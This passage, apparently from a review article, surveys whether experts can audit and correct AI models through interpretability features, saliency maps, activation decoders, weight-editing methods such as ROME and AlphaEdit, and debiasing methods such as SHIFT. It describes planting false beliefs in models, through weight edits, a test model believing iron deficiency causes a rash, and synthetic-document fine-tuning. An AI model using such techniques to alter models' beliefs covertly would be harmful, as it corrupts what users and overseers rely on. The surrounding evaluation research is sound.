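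Everyone improved, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error implies. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least 0.32, given that pattern of rises and falls and whole-number changes that add up to 11 puzzles. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

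The experiment with the grandmasters also had no control condition, whereas the student network was compared with the copy trained on random positions. The grandmasters might have learned the particular concepts, or just to look for the strange moves an engine would play. Schut acknowledges that the experiment did not measure improvement on a concept the grandmasters had not studied, which would have helped to separate the two. Schut replies that top players already work with engines all the time, and that a general improvement would still be useful. That is a good defense of the method as chess training, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters understood the 13 vectors.

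*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises the further objection that grandmasters may miss AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well, not because they lack a concept. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to e3. That weakness makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. A player who could calculate that far could find the move without a new concept. Still, studying a dozen or so positions is unlikely to make a world champion calculate better, so weaker calculation explains the grandmasters' low first scores more easily than it explains their later improvement.

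If the improvement is real, the grandmasters learned from the puzzles without much recognition of the concepts behind them. They never had to say what the puzzles for a concept had in common, and the researchers also found this hard to say. The researchers described one concept as using tactical weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, but admitted that it was unclear what made it a single concept. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

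These experiments also treat AlphaZero as the authority, but an audit is supposed to give that role to the expert. A grandmaster auditing AlphaZero might have marked the bishop move to g5 as a mistake and asked for it to be corrected. In chess, people can settle such a disagreement by playing out the position. A doctor who finds an unfamiliar feature in a medical network has no quick way to tell whether it is an error or something true that doctors don't yet know.

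### Predicting when a medical feature is active

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), of the health technology company Doctolib, tested prediction directly. They studied a system that finds passages in the medical literature to answer a question. A language model turns each question and passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then turns this vector into 3,072 features and keeps only the 64 strongest. The system ranks passages by how closely their features match those of the question.

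The system ranks passages using these features, so they are part of the calculation and not just an approximate description of it. Ranking with them worked better than ranking with the original vectors on the kind of text the system was trained on, but worse on five other medical collections.

A second language model described each feature based on the passages and questions that activated it most. For example, it described one feature as responding to bone tissue and bone regeneration. Five medical experts then read descriptions of 30 features, each with a new passage, and rated how likely the feature was to be active on it. Half of the features were active on their passages. The experts' average ratings were correct for 27 of the 30 passages, and all three errors were missed activations.

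This is the clearest evidence so far that experts can predict features from descriptions, but the test was easy in several ways. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, the top 2% of the list. They counted a feature as active only if it was among the 20 strongest for the passage, and as inactive only if it was completely off, so the experts never saw borderline cases. Averaging five ratings also removes some individual mistakes, and a hospital is unlikely to have five doctors read every description. Even with no false alarms on 15 passages, the actual false-alarm rate could be almost one in five.

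For features in general, the only judges were language models. Their predictions correlated at 0.44 with the features' real activity on the original collection, and at between 0.23 and 0.33 on the others. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.81. This gap may be partly because doctors are better judges than a small language model, and partly because the doctors saw easier features.

One of the paper's examples comes close to showing an error being caught. The question is which laboratory tests newborns need when they are taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. Each feature's contribution to the match is its strength in the question multiplied by its strength in the passage. For the acne passage, the "laboratory" feature contributed 0.183 × 0.306, or about 0.06, while the "infant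 health" feature contributed nothing because its strength was 0.400 in the question but 0 in the passage. The correct passage never uses the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", so it got nothing from the laboratory feature.

A doctor could understand this explanation and might suggest giving more weight to the patient's age. But Bouchacourt and Brison explained the error only after learning from the dataset's labels that the ranking was wrong. A doctor who read the acne passage would also have noticed the problem without seeing any features.

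### Heatmaps at new hospitals

Doctors who use image-recognition systems are more likely to see a saliency map, a heatmap laid over an image to show which areas influenced the network's answer. The map is meant to help a doctor notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of the image.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested part of this idea. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated them at the same hospital, as well as at Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, depending on the network and the site.

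The researchers gave each heatmap a score, which they call anatomical enrichment:

E = share of the heat inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest occupies

If the chest takes up half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, E is 1.6. If the heat is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. If heatmaps reveal errors, correct findings should have higher scores than false ones. The table gives the probability that a random correct finding scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are for the more conventional of the two networks. Confidence here means how far that network's output was above the threshold for reporting a finding.

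| Site | Heatmap score | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The heatmap was informative only in Hanoi, and less so than the network's confidence. Combining the two never improved the detection of errors by more than 0.011, even allowing for statistical uncertainty, and in Hanoi the combination did worse than confidence alone. The researchers had fitted the combination at the original hospital, where, among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be false. In Hanoi, the relationship was reversed. A doctor who had learned at one hospital which heatmaps to distrust could have been misled at the other.

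The study's main limitation is that no doctors looked at the heatmaps. The score only measures whether the heat is on the chest, while a radiologist would also notice if it was on the wrong lung. In a set of Stanford images, the hottest point fell inside the area radiologists had marked for at most 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by other radiologists. Some of the heatmaps that missed might still be useful to someone reading the images.

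But even a perfectly placed heatmap shows only which area of an image influenced the network's output, not what in that area did. If a drainage tube lies beside a patient's collapsed lung, the heatmap will highlight the right area whether the network is responding to the lung or to the tube. A feature labelled "tube" would distinguish the two cases, which is the main argument for showing doctors features as well as heatmaps.

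### Internal signs of a failed outline

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, used features to detect errors in networks that outline tumors on medical scans. They counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with one drawn by an expert. Then they trained SAEs at six layers and compared the features in successful and failed cases.

In prostate scans, failed cases activated fewer features, and more weakly. The averages differed by about 1.8 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random success would score higher than a random failure about 90% of the time. In one failure, the features for two regions of the prostate were as active as usual, but the "tumor" feature was barely active.

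The researchers trained a classifier to predict failures from all the features at once, and they report that it detected failures better than methods based on the network's output, such as its confidence. The classifier also ranks the features by how much they contribute to the prediction, so a doctor could in principle see why it raised a warning.

Two radiologists checked a selection of the labels and agreed with all of them. This is evidence that experts can recognise the features, but the task was easy because the researchers had only labelled features whose active area already overlapped substantially with a region that experts had marked. The radiologists did not have to predict when the features would be active or use them to judge an outline.

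The classifier, not the radiologists, detected the errors, and some of the features it relied on most had no meaning a person could identify. A radiologist might therefore get a useful warning without an explanation. Even a readable explanation may not show whether the network made an error. A weak "tumor" feature could mean that the network missed a tumor or that there was no tumor to find.

Ma and colleagues also use the classifier to correct outlines. They divide the scan into small patches and erase any part of the outline in a suspicious patch. This can remove healthy tissue from the outline but cannot add a tumor that the network missed. It also leaves the network unchanged, so the same mistake can recur in the next scan. Since the meaning of the heatmap scores changed between hospitals, a hospital should test a failure detector on its own scans before relying on it.

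### Asking about activations in plain language

Reading lists of features is slow, and most doctors would rather ask a question. Several research groups have trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Barez's investigator is a tool of this kind, and would tell a doctor that a diagnosis was based on iron deficiency.

LatentQA, from 2024, introduced a simple way to train a decoder, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers give the model under study an instruction, such as to answer as a cautious doctor, and record its activations. They insert these activations into the decoder in place of the vectors for ordinary words, and ask it how the first model will behave. Because the researchers wrote the instruction, they know the right answer and can train the decoder to give it. The method can also run in reverse, starting from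 a chosen answer and working back to change the first model. Barez proposes to make corrections this way.

Activation Oracles, from 2025, extend this training to a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text that came before or after the activations. The aim is for the decoder to answer kinds of questions that were not in its training. Predictive Concept Decoders, also from 2025, use one network to reduce the activations to a short list of active concepts, and the decoder receives only this list. An expert can check the answer against the list, although she still depends on the labels for the concepts.

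The main objection is that the decoder may answer from its own knowledge. Suppose a patient is tired, pale and short of breath, and a doctor asks the decoder what the medical model assumed. The decoder, which was also trained on medical textbooks, could recover the symptoms from the model's activations, infer that iron deficiency is likely, and report this as the model's assumption. The answer would sound right even if the model had assumed something else. Millicent Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that decoders can do well on common tests without access to the other model's activations, and that the decoders' descriptions often reflect their own knowledge.

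A probe powerful enough to compute the answer itself has the same problem, but it is harder to notice here because the decoder's mistakes are fluent and plausible. A decoder that guesses will usually be right when the model's assumptions are medically normal, but the same guess will hide a strange belief, which is where an auditor most needs help.

Researchers can test whether a decoder's output depends on the model's activations by giving the decoder only the patient's symptoms as text. If it does equally well, the activations have added nothing. A better test uses a model with a planted false belief, such as that iron deficiency causes a rash. If the decoder's own training never included the false belief and it reports the rash, it must have got this from the activations. If it reports tiredness, a real symptom of iron deficiency, it is probably relying on medical knowledge from its own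 training.

### Measuring whether experts catch more errors

Even an accurate explanation might not help a doctor catch a model's mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study of clinicians in which showing explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. Finding out whether features or decoders do better would require a similar trial.

Such a trial needs cases in which the model is known to be wrong, and it has to count false alarms. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 diagnoses, of which 20 are wrong. Without explanations, she rejects 8 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. With explanations, she rejects 14 of the wrong ones and 32 of the right ones. This would look like a large improvement if the trial counted only the errors she caught. But she has become more suspicious in general, and more patients with correct diagnoses would undergo unnecessary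 tests.

Some of the doctors should also receive explanations taken from other patients with similar symptoms. If they catch as many errors as doctors who see the real explanations, the content of the explanations is not helping. A third group should see only the model's confidence, which is easy to display and outperformed the heatmaps at all three sites.

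## Correcting stored facts by editing weights

The edits to game boards described earlier changed activations, so they lasted for only one run. To make a correction last, an expert has to change the weights or add something to every run, such as a note in the prompt.

Suppose a language model puts a Bolivian town in Peru. A successful correction would meet five conditions:

- The model gives the right country when someone asks the question used for the correction.
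- It also does so when the question is worded differently.
- The consequences follow, such as the town's currency and its head of state.
- Unrelated knowledge is intact, including the locations of real Peruvian towns nearby.
- Later corrections do not undo this one.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have traditionally tested weight edits only on the original question, its paraphrases and some unrelated questions. They call success on these reliability, generalization and locality, respectively.

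### How ROME rewrites a fact

Much of the later work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact, using causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes much less probable. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that activation carried the information.

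Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs contributed much more than attention.

An MLP ends by multiplying a vector by a matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of facts. The vector that goes in is a key, k, which identifies the subject. The vector that comes out is a value, Wk, which holds what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

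1. Find the key by averaging the vectors that enter W at the end of "Space Needle" in texts with different random openings.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that the key returns the new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

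Here v − Wk is the gap between the value we want and the one W currently returns. C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia, and C⁻¹ makes the change smaller along directions that are common in the keys of other subjects. The update is "rank one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Suppose each key and value has two numbers, and the two numbers in a value stand for Seattle and Paris. W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so its value is (2, 0), meaning Seattle. Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0). We want the Space Needle's value to be (0, 2), meaning Paris.

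If the first number is often large in other keys, C might have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), and Λ is (−2, 2) / 1.25 = (−1.6, 1.6). The new W has rows (0.6, −0.6) and (0.4, 1.6). It returns (0, 2) for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.4) for the market, which still indicates Seattle, though less clearly. Without C, the market's value would have become (0, 1), which indicates Paris.

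Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements to insert into a model. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before. Fine-tuning, which here means training one layer further on the new statement, scored 87.9% on reworded prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects. These scores are lenient because they compare the probabilities of only two answers, and the model might still give a third.

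When Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights to make medicine the physicist Pierre Curie's field, the model went on to write that he had invented the first vaccine. The edit clearly affected more than one sentence, but it included nothing about vaccines. The researchers warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims that are likely to be false, which would be a serious problem in a medical system.

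ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, handles thousands by spreading the changes over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for one layer as

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the new keys and those of M are the values they should return. This balances the new facts against the old keys summarized in C, whereas ROME forces an exact match. Both methods work in one direction only. As *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) points out, "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

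### Following the Space Needle to Paris

If the Space Needle is in Paris, many other answers have to change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects and test for them in six ways. Applied to the Space Needle, four of the tests would be:

- *Logic*: the Space Needle is now in France.
- *Facts about the new answer*: the mayor of the Space Needle's city is now the mayor of Paris.
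- *Facts that lead to the subject*: the restaurant at the top of the Space Needle is now in Paris.
- *Other facts about the subject*: its height and architect are the same as before.

The other two check that the edit works for other names of the same subject, and that adding one answer to a list does not remove the rest. For example, adding a new brother to the musician Prince's list of siblings should not remove his sister.

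Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, and these averages include the easy test with other names. ROME on GPT-2 scored between 26% and 38% on the four tests in the list. When ROME failed on the language model LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in only about a fifth of cases. In the rest, it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer or wrote something like "unknown".

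Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. On LLaMA, it scored 29 points higher than ROME.

Newer editing methods have not closed this gap. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same benchmark on Qwen2.5-7B. ROME scored 14.5%, and AlphaEdit, a more recent method, scored 16.8%. Retrieval, which looks up the relevant correction and adds it to the prompt, did best, but its score of 43.8% is still poor.

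One remedy is to also edit the facts that follow from the corrected one. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find which other facts should change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits a fact together with the related facts that must change and protects others that must not. On multi-step reasoning questions, its method scored 9.4% higher than the strongest earlier method, and the advantage grew with the number of steps. But someone has to supply the related facts, and for a disease that would be a doctor.

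### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit

ROME's success seems to confirm that causal tracing finds where a model stores its facts. Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, both tracing effects and editing success were highest in the middle layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew.

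Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better in layers where tracing finds more information about the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse when tracing found more information there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help more, but tracing was still almost useless for choosing a layer.

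Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The researchers tested only simple facts in models with up to 6 billion weights, so tracing may be a better guide for other kinds of knowledge. But their result undermines an assumption behind Barez's proposal, that finding the components responsible for a mistake shows where to repair it. It also means that a successful repair is weak evidence that someone has found the source of the mistake.

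### Tests with ordinary questions

For several years, published success rates for edits were close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on ordinary questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. They corrected each fact in a fresh copy of the original model, then asked the same question again. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

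Much of the difference came from a practice called teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, and the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model would have begun with "Albert". The tester still gives it "Wilhelm", from which it can easily predict "Conrad" and then "Röntgen". The model gets credit for two of the three words, even though it would have given a user the wrong name.

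The usual tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B stop by itself, ROME's success rate fell from 78.3% to 55.6%. Some edited models repeated Röntgen's name, which was harmless, but others added new errors. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one gave the date and then wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

### Many corrections to one model

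A hospital would make many corrections to the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that a long series of edits with ROME or MEMIT gradually erases earlier edits and disturbs other facts. In the *Mirage* tests, success after 1,000 edits averaged 9.3% across all methods except a form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5%.

AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to prevent this damage. It collects the keys of facts to preserve and allows only changes at right angles to all of them. In the example above, preserving the market's key, (1, 0), means that only the second column of W can change. The new W has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 2). It returns the required (0, 2) for the Space Needle and still returns exactly (1, 0) for the market.

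In a real model, the guarantee holds only approximately and only for the keys in the sample, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of AlphaEdit's published results, including a success rate of about 99% on CounterFact after 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. But the score for neighboring facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. Performance declined after about 5,000 edits, and long series of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and made them worse at refusing unsafe requests.

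The sample of text used to decide what an edit should preserve also matters. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit reduced Qwen3's mathematics and coding scores to almost zero with the usual Wikipedia sample, but a different sample kept them near normal. By the same logic, a hospital should include medical text in the sample, especially text about rare conditions.

Newer methods can make more edits before they corrupt the model. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports 10,000 edits in a row without corruption, and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports 20,877. The best scores, however, come from a return to fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies used fine-tuning badly. Those studies trained the model on each correction until it was learned before starting the next, so later corrections overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training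 goes through the whole list many times. Switching to that order raised one method's success on 1,000 corrections from 75.3% to 99.7%.

The paper's own method, LocFT-BF, trains on small groups of corrections and usually changes a single matrix. The table shows the results of 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, without teacher forcing. "General ability" is the average score on five standard tests, which was 57.3% before editing.

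| Method | Original question | Rewording | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| RLEdit (a second network proposes the changes) | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

The comparison somewhat favors LocFT-BF, because it trains on all the corrections repeatedly while the other methods process them in sequence. The researchers reply that developers can keep a list of corrections and retrain on all of it whenever a new one arrives. This is practical because 3,000 corrections take about 14 minutes at 0.27 seconds each. After the researchers made 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights, it answered 99.8% of the original questions correctly, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

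Fine-tuning results also support Hase and colleagues' conclusion about location. The researchers fine-tuned different parts of every layer in three models, and training almost any part taught the model the corrections nearly perfectly. The choice of part had more effect on how well the model handled rewordings and kept its general ability.

The method handles reworded questions poorly. In the test with 100,000 edits, the edited model answered only 57.6% of them correctly. On CounterFact, the reworded question is often the original with an irrelevant phrase in front of it, and Qwen2.5-7B got just 11.8% of these right. Adding random openings to the training examples raised this to 44.9%. A correction that works in a test might therefore fail when a patient says something unrelated before asking the question.

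LocFT-BF also learned about 98% of 930 medical corrections, but that benchmark doesn't include rewordings. None of these tests measured ripple effects. An average over five general tests could also easily miss damage to the model's knowledge of a rare disease.

### Rules and spatial relations

These methods were designed to correct a single link between a subject and an answer, and a wrong capital city is close to that kind of error. World models also contain rules and spatial relations, but Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

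In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to edit 200 rules from mathematics and physics. For example, they changed the geometric mean of two numbers from √(ab) to √(a + b). The edited model should give the new formula, describe it correctly in words, and calculate the geometric mean of 16 and 9 as 5 instead of 12.

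Causal tracing suggested that models handle these forms in different places. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions depended most on layers 2–4 and numerical examples on layers 13–15. Wang and colleagues therefore made one edit to the early layers for the formula and description, and another to the middle layers for the example.

Each method was scored on whether the new rule was consistent across all three forms. On four models, ROME and MEMIT scored 9–20%, stating the rule in the prompt scored 19–29%, and the new method scored 46–88%. But the new method scored only 41–65% on applying the rule to numbers and 34–52% on leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

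Most of the gain in consistency probably came from teaching the model all three forms rather than from using different layers. On Qwen2-7B, MEMIT scored 19.6% for consistency when the researchers edited each form separately and averaged the results. A version that applied edits for all three forms to the same layers scored 82.5%, and the full method, which uses different layers, scored 87.6%. Using different layers helped more with numerical examples, where it raised the score from about 51% to 64%.

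Spatial errors can have even more consequences, because moving one town changes its distance to every other place. If a model calculates distances from an internal map, correcting the town's position could correct all of them. If it has learned the distances as separate associations, an editor would have to change each one, perhaps in both directions. The coherence tests described earlier can help an expert tell which is the case.

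### Prompts and training documents

Supplying corrections in the prompt lets a doctor read them, delete any that turn out to be wrong, and use them with a closed model. This method has also handled ripple effects better than editing weights. But the underlying error stays in the model and returns whenever the system fails to supply the correction.

The system also has to decide when a correction applies. INLAY, a method tested in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, has trouble with questions about the same subject but a different fact. For example, a note about a town's location should not affect an answer about its population.

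Fine-tuning can use whole documents rather than just a question and its answer. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a way to do this for facts too complex to fit in one sentence. A language model writes a varied set of documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and the developers train the target model on them. Without precautions, the target model tends to mention the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

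Such documents seem better suited to the iron-deficiency correction in Barez's example. ROME needs the name of a subject to compute its key, but the doctor is correcting a link between symptoms and a disease, and that link fails only for one group of patients. An edit attached to "iron deficiency" could change the diagnosis for everyone. A set of case notes could cover both the exception and the many patients for whom the usual assumption is right.

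The doctor would need to write or check those cases, including some outside the group, and set others aside for testing. The developers should repeat the tests after every later correction. This approach also assumes that the doctor can state what the model has got wrong, but there may be no false fact to replace if, for example, a skin-cancer classifier relies on rulers in photographs.

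## Correcting what a network relies on

A skin-cancer classifier that relies on rulers in the photographs is faulty because its diagnosis changes when a ruler appears. It detects the rulers correctly, and detecting them does no harm by itself.

Many biases come from how a network uses a concept. A network can represent a patient's sex, or which hospital's scanner took an image, without harming anyone, as long as its answer does not improperly depend on that information. To measure this reliance, one changes the concept, keeps everything else the same, and sees how much the output changes.

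Only someone who knows the subject can say what a network should not rely on for a given task. A network should use a patient's sex to diagnose anemia, because normal hemoglobin levels differ between men and women, but not to decide how soon a patient with a broken arm gets painkillers.

The usual remedy is more varied data, such as photographs of melanomas without rulers and harmless moles with rulers. Such examples are often scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to use a person's judgment instead.

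### Marking the wrong part of the image

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. They cut small discs from the leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. A network trained on ordinary color photographs reached 89% accuracy, and one trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light, reached 99%.

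The 99% accuracy was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible symptoms. Heatmaps showed that the network used the leaf to classify samples as healthy, but the agar to classify them as infected. The agar under infected leaves reflected light slightly differently, which helped the network in that laboratory but would be no use in a field.

A plant biologist examined the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason. The researchers turned this into a mask A for each image, equal to 1 on the background and 0 on the leaf, and trained the network with an extra penalty:

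loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σ (A_d × g_d)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g_d measures how much the prediction would change if the activation at location d changed slightly. If g_d is 0.5 at a patch of agar and 0.2 at a patch of leaf, only the agar adds to the penalty. The last term, which is standard, discourages large weights θ.

The researchers had no test images without the misleading agar, so they made some by replacing the background. These are the results for the hyperspectral network:

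| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with its average color | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average color of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. The corrected network relied on the leaf, often on the disease spots themselves, which it had not used before. Its lower score on the original images is to be expected, since it no longer used a clue that worked there.

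The same correction failed on the color photographs, even though the expert was right that the network should ignore the background. That network kept using the agar background under every setting the researchers tried. They point out that much of the difference between healthy and diseased leaves lies outside the visible range, so this network had less information to use in place of the agar.

The biologist gave one rule for all the images, which is much less work than correcting explanations one by one. But a mask helps only if the misleading feature is in a different part of the image from the evidence. The method also assumes that the heatmap shows what the network uses, and heatmaps have a mixed record of doing so.

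Schramowski and colleagues also tested a method that needs no access to the network's activations. They used pictures of clothes with a patch in one corner that revealed the correct label during training but was random in the test. Test accuracy was 48%, and adding one copy of each training picture with a randomized patch raised it to 82%. A program acted as the expert and always identified the patch correctly, which a person might not.

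### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Unlike masks, features can separate two things in the same place. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used features to correct a classifier that labels someone as a professor or a nurse from a short biography. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and the data did not determine which of the two the classifier should learn.

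Their method, SHIFT, starts with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and estimates how much each one matters:

effect = m(x, with the feature set to zero) − m(x)

where m measures the classifier's error on the biography x. This left 67 features. The researchers read the texts that activated each one, along with the words it promoted, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. One, for example, promoted words associated with women. They set all 55 to zero, and in one version then trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

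The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender 50% of the time. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
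| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers' judgments worked at least as well as using gender labels to help choose 55 features, and further training brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The researchers didn't need any biographies of male nurses, or to suspect in advance that the classifier relied on gender, because they could have noticed this while reading the features.

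The test was easy in other ways. The language model had only 70 million weights, and it takes no expertise to see that "she" is not evidence that someone is a nurse. A doctor would have to judge features such as "elderly patient", which may reflect prejudice in one diagnosis and a real risk factor in another. SHIFT also removes a feature entirely, including any legitimate use of it.

Size may be the smaller obstacle. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the profession test on three language models with a faster method for finding the important features. The method matched or slightly beat SHIFT with fewer features, so a person would have less to read.

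Another approach gives people a diagram to edit. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* describes a tool that shows which visual concepts an image classifier uses for each class and how they are arranged. In one example, the classifier recognized school buses partly by the foliage behind them. A person can replace the foliage in the diagram with another concept from the network's list. The tool trains a second network to follow the edited diagram, then trains the original network to imitate the second.

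### A penalty on reliance

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, propose a more general method called Mechanistic Shaping. It lets a network keep a concept but trains it not to use the concept in its answer. The researchers, most of them at Goodfire, minimize

L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, R is the ordinary task loss, ω measures reliance on the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute ω, they split the network at one layer. The first part turns the input into an activation z, and the second turns z into a score s(z). If the concept varies along a direction v, then

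ω = average of ν², where ν = ∇s(z) · v

The gradient ∇s(z) lists how fast the score changes with each activation, so ν is how fast it changes along v.

Suppose z has two activations, the second represents a chest drain, and the score is 2z₁ + 3z₂. Then v is (0, 1), ν is 3 and its square is 9. With λ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.9 to the loss. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficient 3, which makes the score depend less on the drain without changing how the network represents it.

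Fel and colleagues tried seven versions of ν. One swaps in another patient's drain value and measures how far the score moves. Another, Gradient × Input, multiplies the 3 by the concept's strength, which is 2 here. The seven versions usually corrected the network about equally well when the activations were fixed. The choice of v mattered much more than the choice of ν.

A probe can give the wrong direction for v. Suppose the first activation, z₁, is c + n and the second, z₂, is n, where c is 1 if there is a drain and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated variation. The best probe subtracts z₂ from z₁, which gives c exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). A score of z₁ + z₂ has no slope along (1, −1), so the penalty would be zero, even though the score equals c + 2n and still depends on the drain.

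The difference between the average activations with and without a drain is (1, 0), which is how the activations change when a drain appears. A penalty along this direction would catch the dependence. In a test with photographs of birds, a penalty along the difference of averages gave about 90% accuracy in the worst group, compared with about 80% for a penalty along a probe's direction. Either direction can be computed from an expert's labelled examples, so using the better one requires no extra work from the expert.

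### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The medical test concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and may then miss untreated patients, who most need help.

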